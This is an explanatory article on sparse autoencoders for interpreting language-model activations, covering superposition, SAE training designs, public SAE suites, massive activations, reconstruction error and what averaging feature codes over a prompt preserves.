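# Sparse autoencoder features and their averages over a prompt as descriptions of a language model's internal state

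## What a language model's activations are, and why people look for features in them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state at one point in a text as a short list of active "features". Each feature has a strength, and researchers give it a readable label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "Korean text". A text of a hundred words yields at least a hundred such lists. Researchers often average them to get one description of the whole text, which they use to classify, search and compare texts. Judging what such an average describes requires knowing what the internal state consists of and why anyone would expect to find features in it.

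### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It first looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of d numbers, where d is the same for every token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token's vector separately.

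Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there, so that after layer ℓ the vector at token t is

$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{mlp}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. The stream's width d runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

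An activation, written x, is the residual-stream vector of d numbers at one token and one layer. A prompt of T tokens gives a table with T rows and d columns at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly downloadable model from Meta with 32 layers and d = 4,096, a prompt of 200 tokens produces 819,200 numbers at a single layer. Attention in these models uses only the current token and earlier ones, so the first row can reflect only the first token, while the last row can reflect the whole prompt.

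### Why single numbers are hard to read

The architecture gives no reason to expect each column of the table to mean something. If we choose a rotation R of the d-dimensional space, multiply by R every matrix that writes into the residual stream, and undo R in every matrix that takes input from it, the numbers in the table change. But the rotations cancel, apart from some details of normalization, so the model makes the same predictions. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that no set of axes is special.

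Trained models depart from this somewhat. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a paper from Anthropic, reports that individual coordinates behave differently from random directions. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. But a coordinate can be statistically unusual without having a meaning that anyone can identify.

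The numbers inside an MLP block look more promising to study one at a time. The block multiplies x by a matrix to get a list of numbers typically four times as long as x, then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix then shrinks the list back to d numbers. Each entry of the long list is a neuron. Because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, rotating the list would change the result, so the axes are special here and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to.

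Some neurons respond to one recognizable kind of text, but many are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the observation that many neurons in today's language models are polysemantic. A neuron's depth in the model seems to matter. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers spread many properties over combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to higher-level facts about the context.

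### Directions with strengths

If meaning does not sit in single coordinates, it may sit in directions, that is, in fixed mixtures of all d coordinates. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that matters for SAEs, every activation is a sum

$$x = b + s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + \dots + s_M v_M,$$

where each v is the direction that belongs to one concept, each s is the strength with which that concept is present (zero if it is absent), and b is a constant offset. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear. The strengths themselves can depend on the text in complicated ways, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out.

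The definition of a concept is less settled than the formula suggests. "Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It leans toward the third, but calls that definition slightly circular and cautions against fixing a definition too early. Most papers use "feature" both for the concepts thought to make up an activation and for the entries in a trained SAE. It is an open question whether the two coincide, so it helps to use "concept" for the idea and "feature" for the SAE's entry.

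The best-known evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", but this evidence is patchy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors scores 75% on a test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger test. The survey also describes a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's numbers) to recover the board. They first tried probes for "black or white", which reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine or yours" later reached 99%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the model may represent the same information linearly under a different description.

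That flexibility is also a problem. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, on which models represent all concepts as directions, from a weak one, on which they represent some concepts that way. The strong version already has counterexamples. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version survives, but it is hard to see what would refute it, and a success with grammatical gender in one model is little evidence about the next concept or the next model. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the name covers a family of claims. A constant offset between pairs of words, a property that a linear probe can recover, and the sum written above, which an SAE needs, are different mathematical objects, and evidence for one need not support another.

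### More directions than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. A few thousand seems far too few for everything a model must distinguish to continue arbitrary text. The superposition hypothesis proposes that the model uses many more directions than dimensions, and that these are only nearly perpendicular. There is room for them because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The difficulty is interference, meaning that a concept that is present also registers faintly along the directions of other concepts.

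Elhage and colleagues showed in the toy-model paper that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to compress five input values into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all five inputs were usually active, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important inputs and dropped the rest. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two inputs in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

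In the pentagon, a single concept present at strength 1 gives a reading of 0.31 along the two neighboring directions and −0.81 along the two far ones. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small threshold removes the 0.31. But if two concepts that are not neighbors, say the first and the third, are both present at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the second direction. The second concept then reads 0.62 although it is absent, while the two present concepts read 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works only if such collisions are rare.

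How many dimensions this takes depends on how the model reads the information back out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers M concepts, at most k of which are present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(M/k) is enough. If a linear probe must recover each concept's strength, the number needed grows roughly with k², and giving the probe a threshold barely helps. Doubling the number of concepts present at once therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading, but only about doubles those needed for unrestricted decoding. In both cases M can be exponentially larger than d, so the hypothesis is mathematically possible.

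None of this establishes that large language models work this way, and according to the toy-model paper, it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since with more concepts than neurons, some neurons must serve several concepts. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can have other causes. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists some of these, the simplest being concepts whose directions are exactly perpendicular to each other but do not line up with the neurons.

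Bricken and colleagues give another reason a neuron can be polysemantic. Suppose four situations are equally likely, each has its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model can predict that token perfectly but must split its probability equally among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

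Some researchers now doubt that neurons are such poor units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced behaviors to sets of neurons as small as the matching sets of SAE features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found thousands of small neuron groups that recur across prompts.

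### A basis and a dictionary

If both hypotheses hold, recovering the strengths from an activation is harder than changing coordinates, because the directions do not form a basis. A basis of a d-dimensional space has exactly d independent vectors, so finding an activation's coordinates means solving d equations in d unknowns, which have exactly one solution. An overcomplete dictionary has m vectors, with m greater than d. This gives d equations in m unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions if they have any. In the earlier pentagon example, the first and third concepts at strength 1 each give the same point in the plane as the second concept at strength 0.62.

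The problem becomes solvable if we assume that few concepts are present at a time, because we can then look for a description with few nonzero entries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a condition under which this works. If no text needs more than k entries, and any 2k of the directions are linearly independent by some margin, then each activation has only one description with k entries or fewer. The pentagon meets the condition for k = 1, since any two of its directions are independent. It fails for k = 2, because four directions in a plane are never independent. In the example above, the shortest description names the second concept, which is absent, and omits the two that are present. The condition is much easier to meet in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it applies to the model's own directions, which nobody knows beforehand. Yao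 and colleagues also note that sparsity reduces the ambiguity but does not, in general, remove it.

An SAE learns such a dictionary from a large sample of activations, together with a quick rule for choosing the strengths. Researchers often call the result a basis: Arora and colleagues write of "SAE bases", and Bricken and colleagues of an "overcomplete linear basis". This usage is loose, because a basis for a d-dimensional space has exactly d vectors, and an SAE can have many more features than that. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active at a token on average, while d rarely exceeds some tens of thousands in language models. The activation and the basis together determine a coordinate, but the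 strength of an SAE feature also depends on the rule that chose one description among the many possible ones.

### One vector per prompt

An SAE with m features turns the table of T rows and d columns into one with T rows and m columns, mostly zeros. Each row, written z, is the code of one token. The new table is easier to read, but its number of rows, T, still differs from prompt to prompt. A standard classifier has a fixed number of weights, so it needs a fixed number of inputs. Similarity searches compare two vectors entry by entry, so the vectors must have the same length, as they must in any comparison between two collections of prompts. Laying the rows end to end and padding the shorter prompts with zeros would make the lengths equal, but row 7 of one prompt would still have no particular relation to row 7 of another, and one extra word at the start would shift everything after it.

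Researchers therefore pool the rows into a single vector, most simply by taking their mean,

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{T}\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_T),$$

which has m entries whether the prompt is a sentence or a chapter. The interest in such summaries is current. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include preliminary work on "turn-averaged" SAEs, where the unit is a whole turn of a conversation and no longer a single token.

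Whether the mean feature vector describes the model's internal state depends on what the average preserves of the T codes, and on whether the features are real units of the model or a convenient description that researchers impose afterward. Bricken and colleagues deliberately left the latter possibility open.

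## How a sparse autoencoder turns one activation into a short list of features

An SAE computes a code z from a token's activation x, then rebuilds the activation from z alone. Training adjusts the SAE's weights so that the rebuilt vector x̂ is close to x even though most entries of z are zero.

### The encoder and the decoder

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as

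$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix has m rows, one per feature. Multiplying a row by x and adding that feature's offset from b_enc gives a first estimate of how strongly the feature is present. The activation rule σ then sets most of these estimates to zero, including all negative ones. The decoder matrix has m columns, and column i is the decoder direction of feature i. The second formula therefore starts from a constant vector and adds each active feature's direction multiplied by that feature's strength. This is the sum from the linear representation hypothesis, with learned directions in place of the model's unknown ones.

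Training minimizes, over billions of activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(z),$$

where S(z) is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets its weight. Some designs drop the penalty and impose a fixed limit on the number of active features. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for.

A small example shows what the formulas do. Take an activation with two numbers, x = (2, 4), and an SAE with three features, whose decoder directions are

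$$u_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad u_2 = (0,\,1), \qquad u_3 = (0.6,\,0.8).$$

Let both offsets be zero, and let the encoder use the same three vectors as the decoder, which is how Lieberum and colleagues initialize their SAEs before training. The readings are then 2, 4 and 0.6·2 + 0.8·4 = 4.4. If all three went into the code, the reconstruction would be (2, 4) + 4.4·(0.6, 0.8) = (4.64, 7.52). That is far too long, because feature 3 overlaps with the other two and the same content counts twice. If the activation rule keeps only the largest reading, the code is z = (0, 0, 4.4) and

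$$\hat{x} = 4.4 \cdot (0.6,\,0.8) = (2.64,\,3.52).$$

The reconstruction error is x − x̂ = (−0.64, 0.48). Its squared length is 0.64, compared with 20 for x, so one active feature accounts for all but 3.2% of the activation's squared length.

Two other codes, (2, 4, 0) and (0, 1.33, 3.33), fit better than the single feature because they rebuild x exactly. Which code is best depends on the sparsity penalty. If the penalty is λ for each active feature, the single feature has a total loss of 0.64 + λ and each exact code has a loss of 2λ, so the single feature has the lowest loss whenever λ is above 0.64. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, the second exact code has a lower loss than the first, because its strengths add up to 4.67 instead of 6.

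The encoder computes every reading in one multiplication, without searching through these possibilities. Its readings for features 2 and 3 are 4 and 4.4, but the pair would need strengths of 1.33 and 3.33. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce such mismatches, but when there are more features than dimensions, a single multiplication followed by a cutoff cannot, in general, remove them all.

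### How different designs enforce sparsity

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models. Both groups used ReLU as the activation rule and the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 norm, as the penalty. This penalty is meant to switch off irrelevant features, but it also weakens the relevant ones, an effect called shrinkage. In the example, if only feature 3 is active with strength z₃, the loss is (4.4 − z₃)² + 0.64 + λz₃, which is smallest at z₃ = 4.4 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best strength is 3.9, although 4.4 would give a better reconstruction.

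When Templeton and colleagues scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, they kept this design but multiplied each feature's strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long, without changing the reconstruction. Most later SAEs avoid the problem by fixing every decoder direction at length 1.

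TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest readings at each token, setting the rest to zero, as in the example with k = 1. Without the penalty, training no longer shrinks the strengths of the active features, and the researcher sets L0, the average number of active features per token, directly by choosing k. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied this rule to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. At the same sparsity and squared error, TopK reconstructions changed the model's predictions less than those of other activation rules. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, so a comma gets as many as a dense technical term.

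*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) loosens that constraint by sharing the budget across a batch of tokens. The rule keeps the B·k largest readings across all B tokens in the batch, so complicated tokens can have more features than simple ones. A token's code would then depend on which other tokens were in the batch. Researchers therefore replace the shared budget with one fixed threshold for all features after training, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

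JumpReLU SAEs use thresholds from the start. Each feature i has its own learned threshold θᵢ, and

$$z_i = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if } r_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where rᵢ is the reading. With a threshold of 4.2 for every feature in the example, feature 3 passes at its full strength of 4.4 and the others vanish. The penalty is λ times the number of active features, so a feature's strength does not affect its cost. This count jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, and the designers substitute an approximate slope near each threshold. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replaced the plain count with a penalty on the squared distance between the count and a target, which lets them choose L0 in advance, as with TopK.

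Matryoshka SAEs change the dictionary and can use any of these activation rules. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fixes a series of increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m and requires the first m₁ features to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first m₂, and so on. The early features must therefore cover the broad content of the text, while later ones can add detail. One motivation is to reduce feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific feature covers the same content. If a general feature among the first m₁ stopped firing in those cases, features outside the first m₁ could not make up for it in the first reconstruction.

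The activation rule appears to matter less for interpretability than for reconstruction. In a study that Lieberum and colleagues summarize, human raters found features from JumpReLU and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable.

### What width and L0 trade off

Researchers usually judge a reconstruction by two measures. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

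$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 − FVU is the fraction of variance explained. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance.

The other measure, added loss, is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. To measure it, researchers run the model, replace the activation at each token with x̂ at the chosen layer, and then run the remaining layers. An increase of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability, in a geometric average. Unlike FVU, which counts errors in all directions equally, added loss depends on which directions the later layers use. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU for SAEs on the residual stream and SAEs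 on the outputs of single blocks, but consistently higher added loss for the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because earlier layers can influence later ones only through the residual stream, while one block's output is a small part of that stream.

Raising L0 improves both measures but makes the list of features longer. Raising the width improves them at the same L0, so the list stays short, but the larger dictionary takes more compute to train and its features are typically narrower and rarer. When Lieberum and colleagues increased the width from about 16,000 to 524,000, most features fired less often, but a small group still fired extremely often. A feature that is active at a large share of all tokens will be prominent in the mean of almost any prompt. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty to target such features, which left none active at more than 10% of tokens.

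A wide dictionary can contain many features that never fire. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, roughly 65% of the 34 million features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, compared with about 2% in their SAE with one million features. Later training methods have largely solved this problem. A wider SAE may also split a broad feature into several specialized ones without covering anything new, so a larger m does not guarantee a richer description.

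Good scores do not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but failed to recover those features. When some of the known features were much more common than others, these three designs recovered only 7–9% of the known features, almost all from the most common.

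Reconstruction quality also varies within a prompt. In the middle of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error was near zero at the first few tokens, rose rapidly, and then gradually leveled off. Of the kinds of text they tested, their SAEs added the least loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They attribute the higher loss on the proceedings to mostly English training data. A mean feature vector therefore combines codes of uneven quality, and a comparison between prompts in two languages may partly reflect how well the SAE handles each language.

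### Working with a pretrained SAE

Few researchers train their own SAEs for large models. The first Gemma Scope release took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. Its successor (Google DeepMind, 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released one SAE each for the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All of these are free to download.

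| Suite | Models | Layers | Width | L0 | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | All; three layers of 27B | 16K to 1M | Several per width, including about 60 | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | All; 1M width at four layers per model | 16K to 1M | 10 to 150 | McDougall and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | All | 32K and 128K | 50 | *Llama Scope* |
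| Goodfire | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Layer 19; layer 50 | Not stated | 91; 121 | Goodfire |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 | *Qwen-Scope* |

For most tasks with Gemma Scope 2, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* download page recommends a width of 64K or 256K and an L0 between 30 and 60.

An SAE fits only the model, layer and location it was trained on. If it were applied one layer later, it would receive vectors of a different kind. This mistake is easy to make because Gemma Scope counts layers from zero, so "layer 12" is the thirteenth. Moving between a base model and its chat version is less risky. Lieberum and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to reconstruct activations of the chat version, and the added loss was almost as low as with SAEs trained on the chat version itself, although FVU looked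 somewhat worse. Goodfire, by contrast, trained its SAEs on a million real chatbot conversations. It also removed "toxic" features before release, so the code for an abusive prompt may contain no feature that marks the abuse.

The scale of an activation also affects which features appear in the code. In the earlier example, halving the activation would lower the reading for feature 3 from 4.4 to 2.2, below the threshold of 4.2, and the code would be all zeros. Activations differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers, so researchers usually divide them by a constant before training. The SAE weights in both Gemma Scope releases already include this constant, so users can feed in raw activations. For SAEs whose weights don't include it, users must apply the same scaling themselves.

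The first token needs separate treatment because many models use a special marker at the start of every text, and activations there can be far larger than elsewhere. Lieberum and colleagues trained only on activations from ordinary tokens, so their SAEs never learned to describe the marker. Researchers usually include the marker when running the language model, since the other activations depend on it, and discard its code afterward. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) does this with Gemma Scope. It selects an SAE by layer, width and L0, puts the marker before each document, and excludes the marker and any padding from the data. A mean feature vector should leave out the same positions.

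After training, features are numbered columns without names. To label one, researchers search a large body of text for the passages where the feature is strongest, give these to a language model, and ask it to describe briefly what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists feature 33,536 of Goodfire's 70B SAE under the machine-written label "measurement and version updates". McDougall and colleagues test such labels by giving a language model the label and a shuffled list of passages and asking which passages activate the feature. Labels made this way describe what activates a feature most strongly and can miss what activates it weakly. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

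### Massive activations

The trouble with the first token is one case of a wider effect. In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values in a handful of coordinates. Early MLP blocks produce these "massive activations", which turn each of these tokens into an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on the middle layers of ten models. Between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction, the first principal component, which is the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the overall score splits into two parts:

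$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs rebuilt the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the unexplained fraction of the variance outside that direction is about FVU_total/(1 − w). In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The main direction mostly reflects which tokens are attention sinks, so someone who wants to describe a text cares about the rest.

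An SAE can rebuild the main direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose remaining parts cancel out. Both solutions are equally good under TopK, and most of the SAEs learned the second, with 38 to 106 features involved per model. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features active at tokens with massive activations were at least partly aligned with the main direction, which leaves almost no room to represent the token's content.

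Which of these features an SAE learns depends largely on its random start, even though predictions get much worse when researchers set one of them to zero. In the five most affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features with a counterpart from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. Although this older penalty shrinks feature strengths, it favors the solution with a single well-aligned feature, because partly aligned features need larger strengths to have the same effect.

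Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This cut the error in the rest of the activation by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Users of an existing SAE can ignore the few percent of features that align with the main direction.

How much this matters for a downloaded SAE depends on how its makers prepared the data. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside the main direction was only 2–5% higher than the reported total. For Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the reported total, and for Qwen-Scope about 99 times. The Qwen-Scope figure is misleading because its makers excluded extremely long activations from training. When Delisle and Tan left out such activations, about 0.8% of the total, the gap almost disappeared. Dropping the first token is enough for Llama-3.1-8B,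 where it reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but not for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stayed at 99.7%. For Qwen models, excluding tokens by the length of their activations is therefore safer than excluding them by position.

The effect on averaged features may be smaller. Delisle and Tan also averaged features over up to 64 tokens and, for each of four labeling tasks, trained classifiers on the 20 most informative features. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the standard and corrected SAEs. But choosing features for their relation to the labels would tend to exclude those that rebuild the main direction, so this result is weak evidence about searches or comparisons that use the whole vector.

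### The structure of the remaining error

Every SAE reconstructs activations with some error. If this error were random noise, averaging over many tokens should shrink it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it is noise by trying to predict it. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted a linear map from each activation x to its error x − x̂. The map explained 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe also explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

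Gemma Scope's SAEs were missing whole groups of directions. Their reconstructions are also about 10% shorter than the original activations, but if this shrinkage were the explanation, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured value was around 0.5.

This suggests splitting the error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. The linear part shrinks as the dictionary grows, as expected if this part contains features the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers, at fixed L0, the nonlinear part stayed at about the same fraction of the variance across all available widths. If that trend continues, widening the dictionary will not remove the nonlinear part, though raising L0 does reduce it. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, but few SAEs were available for those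 layers.

The makeup of the nonlinear part is less clear. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both results are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer undiscovered features, but the differences are small and come from a single starting SAE.

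The encoder's shortcuts account for little of the reconstruction error. When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower step-by-step search for good strengths, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, and the nonlinear part of the error hardly changed. The nonlinear part also matters to the model. Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction reduced the added loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

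The errors are also concentrated on certain tokens. A large SAE reconstructs most of the same tokens poorly as a small one, so a wider dictionary improves the average without making the codes equally reliable across texts. Training on the kind of text being analyzed may help more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained on the same model's activations for clinical text only. On clinical text, the specialized SAEs left a smaller error, and a smaller share of it was linear structure that a dictionary could in principle have captured. A general-purpose SAE thus seems to lack some of the features needed to describe medical notes, and averaging its codes cannot supply them.

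## What happens to the numbers when features are averaged over a prompt

Averaging is one of several ways to combine a prompt's T codes into a single vector, and a prompt that looks unusual under one pooling method can look ordinary under another.

### Five ways to pool

Let $z_{t,i}$ be the strength of feature i at token t, and let $n_i$ be the number of tokens on which feature i is active. The common pooling rules give each feature one number:

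| Rule | Value for feature i | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_{t,i}$ | Average strength per token |
| Sum | $\sum_t z_{t,i}$ | Total strength over the prompt |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_{t,i}$ | Strength of the strongest firing |
| Firing rate | $n_i/T$ | Share of tokens on which the feature is active |
| Last token | $z_{T,i}$ | Strength at the end of the prompt |

The last token's code alone can serve as a description of the prompt because attention lets the last activation reflect the whole prompt. However, this leaves out all the other codes, and the last code can represent no more features than any other single code.

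All five rules assume that the SAE encodes each token separately before pooling. *SLAM* (2026), which searches for features tied to sentence structure, gives two reasons for this order. SAEs are trained on the activations of single tokens, so an averaged activation is unlike their training inputs. Averaging first also merges positions that distinguish one sentence structure from another.

### What the mean preserves

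The decoder multiplies a code by a matrix and adds a constant, so averaging before or after decoding makes no difference:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat{x}_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(W_{\text{dec}}\,z_t + b_{\text{dec}}\right) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\bar{z} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Decoding the mean feature vector therefore gives exactly the average of the T reconstructions. If $e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ is the reconstruction error at token t, and bars stand for averages over the prompt, then

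$$\bar{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\bar{z} + b_{\text{dec}} + \bar{e}.$$

The mean feature vector determines the prompt's average activation up to the average reconstruction error, and so does the sum if the number of tokens, T, is known. The average activation can't be recovered in this way from each feature's maximum or firing rate.

We can check this with the three-feature SAE from the previous section, which keeps only the largest reading. It encoded the activation (2, 4) as (0, 0, 4.4), with an error of (−0.64, 0.48). Suppose the prompt has a second token with activation (5, 0). Its readings are 5, 0 and 3, so its code is (5, 0, 0), which decodes to exactly (5, 0). The mean code for the two tokens is (2.5, 0, 2.2), which decodes to (3.82, 1.76). The mean activation is (3.5, 2), so the error is (−0.32, 0.24), half of the first token's error.

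The mean code cannot be recovered from the average activation, because many different codes decode to the same point. If the SAE encoded the average activation (3.5, 2) directly, the readings would be 3.5, 2 and 3.7, and the SAE would keep only feature 3. The mean code correctly shows that features 1 and 3 were both active. So the mean code contains information that the average activation does not, provided that the individual codes were right.

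How much the average error matters depends on its structure. Suppose each error consists of a part c that is the same at every token and a random part with mean zero and expected squared length σ². If the random parts are independent of each other, the expected squared length of the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{e} \rVert^2 = \lVert c \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

With ‖c‖² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.8, this is 1 for a single token, 0.28 for ten tokens and about 0.2 for a thousand. Averaging over more tokens cannot reduce it below 0.2. Neighboring tokens share most of their context, so their errors are probably not independent, and the random part should shrink more slowly than the formula implies.

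In practice, the systematic part of the error is substantial. Engels and colleagues showed this by fitting a linear map from activations to errors. If that map is M and the unpredicted remainder is n, then $e_t = M x_t + n_t$ apart from a constant, and averaging gives $\bar{e} = M\bar{x} + \bar{n}$. Averaging may shrink the remainder, but the predictable part of the average error is still M applied to the average activation.

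### Firing rate times strength

Each entry of the mean feature vector is a product of two quantities. If feature i is active on at least one token,

$$\bar{z}_i = \frac{n_i}{T} \cdot \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t:\,z_{t,i}>0} z_{t,i} = (\text{firing rate}) \times (\text{mean strength when active}).$$

A feature's mean over a prompt is the fraction of tokens on which it fires multiplied by its average strength on those tokens. A weak feature that is always on can therefore have the same mean as a strong feature that is rarely on. For example, if feature A has strengths 2, 2, 2, 2 over four tokens and feature B has strengths 8, 0, 0, 0, both have a mean of 2. If the prompt continues for twelve more tokens on which neither fires, both means fall to 0.5.

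| | A, 4 tokens | B, 4 tokens | A, 16 tokens | B, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Maximum | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Firing rate | 100% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Mean strength when active | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
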